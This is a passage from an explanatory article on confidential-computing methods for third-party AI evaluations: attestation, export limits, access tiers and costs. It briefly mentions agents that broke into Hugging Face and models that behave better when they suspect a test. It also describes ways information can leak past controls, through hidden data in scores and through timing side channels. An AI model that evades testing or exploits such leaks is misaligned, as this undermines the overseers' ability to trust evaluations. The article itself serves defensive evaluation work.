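The guarantee was also weaker than the announcement suggests. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge its limits. Gemini relied partly on Google's private functions, which would have taken too long to rewrite, so AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its questions. Part of the cloud software was not reproducible. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report. Enclaves normally protect a customer unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire, but here Google was both the cloud company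 and the other party to the test.

Google might therefore have found a way to read the questions if it had been determined to. It had little reason to try, and accidental exposure was the more likely danger. The set-up protected against accidents better than an API would have, because the questions never passed through Google's ordinary logs. An evaluator with questions about bioweapons should ask for stronger protections, starting with a cloud that the developer doesn't own and an attestation service that it doesn't run.

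### Is the tested model the one people use?

A good test result means little if the company submits one model for testing and sells another, and evaluators can hardly tell from the answers that this has happened. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, even probes with full access to small classifiers were poor at detecting when a company had returned the answer to a different query.

Evaluators can use attestation to check whether the public service runs the same model they tested. The enclave calculates a hash of the weights it loads for the test and includes it in the signed report. If the public service also runs in an enclave, it can produce its own report, and if the two hashes match, the weights are identical. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes putting signed test results in a public registry, where users could check that they are talking to the model that passed.

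A new system prompt can change a chatbot's answers without changing its weights, so the fingerprint should cover the prompt and any filters too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that already comes close to this. The service publishes a policy that outsiders can verify, listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

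A hash shows only whether two files are identical, not how much they differ. If a company stored the same weights at lower precision to save money, the hash would change completely, although the model might behave almost exactly as before. Someone would have to decide which changes require a new test. A helpful-only version also can't match the public model's hash, because its weights differ by design. Evaluators who test one still have to take the developer's word that it is closely related to the released model.

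The public service must also run on hardware that supports confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running an AI service this way to protect users' messages, the model or both. But according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's own AI chips (TPUs) did not yet support confidential computing in October 2025. Without that support, a Gemini service running on TPUs couldn't produce a report to compare with the one from AVERI's test.

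### How much information may leave?

An enclave hides what happens inside it, but evaluators still need to get test results out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, would control what they receive through a standard interface and an exit check. The interface would let evaluators measure a model's internal activity without revealing its weights, and the exit check would limit how much information anyone could extract. The proposal describes three ways to set up such a facility, which differ in how they distribute trust among those involved. It treats the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

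A daily limit on the data leaving a secure environment can make stealing a model's weights impractically slow. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), takes up 140 gigabytes. If no more than one megabyte a day may leave, a thief would need 140,000 days, or about 383 years, to extract the weights. Compressing them to 4 bits each would cut this to about 96 years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

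One megabyte a day is still enough for many evaluations. Suppose a hidden layer of this model produces 8,192 numbers for each token, stored at 2 bytes per number. The evaluator could export the raw activations for only about 61 tokens a day, a paragraph at most. But Goyal and colleagues detected lies quite well after averaging one layer's activations over each reply and compressing them to 256 numbers. That is 512 bytes per reply, so the evaluator could export the compressed activations for 3,000 replies in two days. If the evaluator trained the lie detector inside the environment, only the detector's score would have to leave.

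The same limit does not protect short secrets. The number of layers in the model fits in a single byte, and a sentence explaining how the company filters its training data might take up 100 bytes, which is one ten-thousandth of a day's allowance.

Even an environment that releases only scores can leak confidential information. A score between 0 and 100 with two decimal places can take 10,001 values, which is about 13 bits of information. A dishonest evaluator could hide about 166 characters of text in the scores of 100 test runs. Rounding to whole percentages would halve that, and capping the number of runs would reduce it further, but honest evaluators would also lose precision and the chance to repeat a test.

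Short secrets therefore need other protection. If the test only needs the model, the developer can keep documents about training methods out of the environment. Both sides can also check that the code calculates what it is supposed to. If evaluators must read a secret to do their work, the developer has to rely on a contract.

### RUSI's access tiers and controls

Theft of model weights is only one of many things that can go wrong in an evaluation. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, brought together evaluators, AI companies and security specialists to map these risks. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative.

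They rate a risk as high if the attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. The table shows the risks they rate as high for five types of access, and some of the controls they suggest.

| Type of access | Risks rated high | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Getting past the model's safeguards | Time-limited testing, agreed procedure for disclosing weaknesses |
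| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Enclaves, environments that allow no exports, logged sessions |
| Changing the model's internals | Tampering, removal of safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the test | Isolated fine-tuning, vetting of evaluators, passwords that expire automatically |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods, accidental exposure | Access to separate parts as needed, security training |
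| Computing infrastructure | Stolen passwords, access that outlasts the test | Hardware security keys, regular checks for unused accounts |

According to Hurel and colleagues, letting evaluators change a model is the riskiest type of access overall. Evaluators still need to fine-tune models for some tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer can let them fine-tune a separate copy and delete it afterwards, so that no customer uses the altered model.

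Much of the table covers ordinary computer security. In March 2026, thieves used a stolen key to take $600,000 of METR's credits. An enclave would have made no difference, but a key that expired at the end of each test or had a low spending limit might have prevented the theft or reduced the loss.

Some of the controls conflict with mutual privacy. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review the pattern of evaluators' queries to catch anyone copying the model by collecting its answers, but reading the queries would also reveal the test to the developer. Instead, the two sides could agree on a program that counts the queries inside the enclave and raises an alarm if there are too many, or they could give the logs to a third party to review.

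RUSI's access tiers use the names AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but RUSI moves raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2 and adds the weights themselves and full training data to AL3. A developer that knew only the original tiers could agree to "AL3" believing that evaluators would not get its weights.

### Costs and trust in the hardware

Enclaves slow computers slightly because data must be encrypted as it moves between the main processor and the AI chip. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) puts the slowdown at about 5 to 7% for ordinary use of a model. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave services, but Trask and colleagues cite a similar figure from Nvidia. Older set-ups without AI chips do worse. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* cost 2.2 times as much as running the same tests on an ordinary processor.

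Measuring a model's internals takes more time. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, recorded the activations of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight chips. The enclave added 33 to 38% to the running time. That figure excludes the delay from the measuring tool, which has to turn off a shortcut that normally makes models fast. In one set of timings by McCann-Sayles and Verma, a task took 0.445 seconds in normal use, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. The secure measurement took almost five times as long as normal use, but most of the delay came from the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better-designed tool could remove some of the delay.

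Human work takes more time than computing does, and Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Much of this work would be the same for every test, so a permanent facility with standard contracts and software that both sides had already approved could save most of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

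Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off. A developer that rents it could stop a test that seemed to be going badly and blame a technical fault. The evaluator or a neutral facility should therefore host the test where possible, and the evaluator should be free to report any interruption.

Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. If the secret keys in its chips leaked, or it mishandled its certificates, attestation would prove nothing. The lowest layer of software is closed source, so outsiders can't rebuild it. However, all customers get the same version, and an attacker couldn't easily alter it for just one of them. Information can also leak without anyone breaking the encryption. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) warns that the time a model takes to produce each token can reveal something about the text it is processing.

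France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that confidential computing isn't enough by itself to secure a whole system, and advises using it only where the security benefits outweigh the cost of development. The benefits would rarely outweigh that cost for a public benchmark. The case is much stronger for a classified set of questions or the weights of a leading model, provided the usual passwords, vetting and contracts remain in place.

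### Tests that a closed environment would spoil

Some evaluations depend on observing a company's live operations, which a secure environment removes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are good enough. Copying the model into an enclave doesn't help, because an evaluator who wants to know whether staff respond to alarms has to watch real alarms arrive and talk to the people on duty.

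Studies of human users are also difficult to run in a secure environment. To find out whether a model would help an amateur plan an attack, researchers give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then compare how far they get. The volunteers need to search the web, take notes and return to the problem over days. If the environment made the model awkward to use, the study could underestimate the danger.

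Agents present a similar problem because much of what they do involves other systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could not have done so from a computer with no outside connection, and testing them on one might have shown nothing unusual. But it would be reckless to connect an agent with weak safeguards to the real internet just to test it. Evaluators can instead build an imitation of the internet inside the environment, but it has to be realistic because some models behave better when they suspect a test. Before relying on the result, evaluators could check whether the model behaves differently on the same harmless tasks in the closed environment and in normal use.
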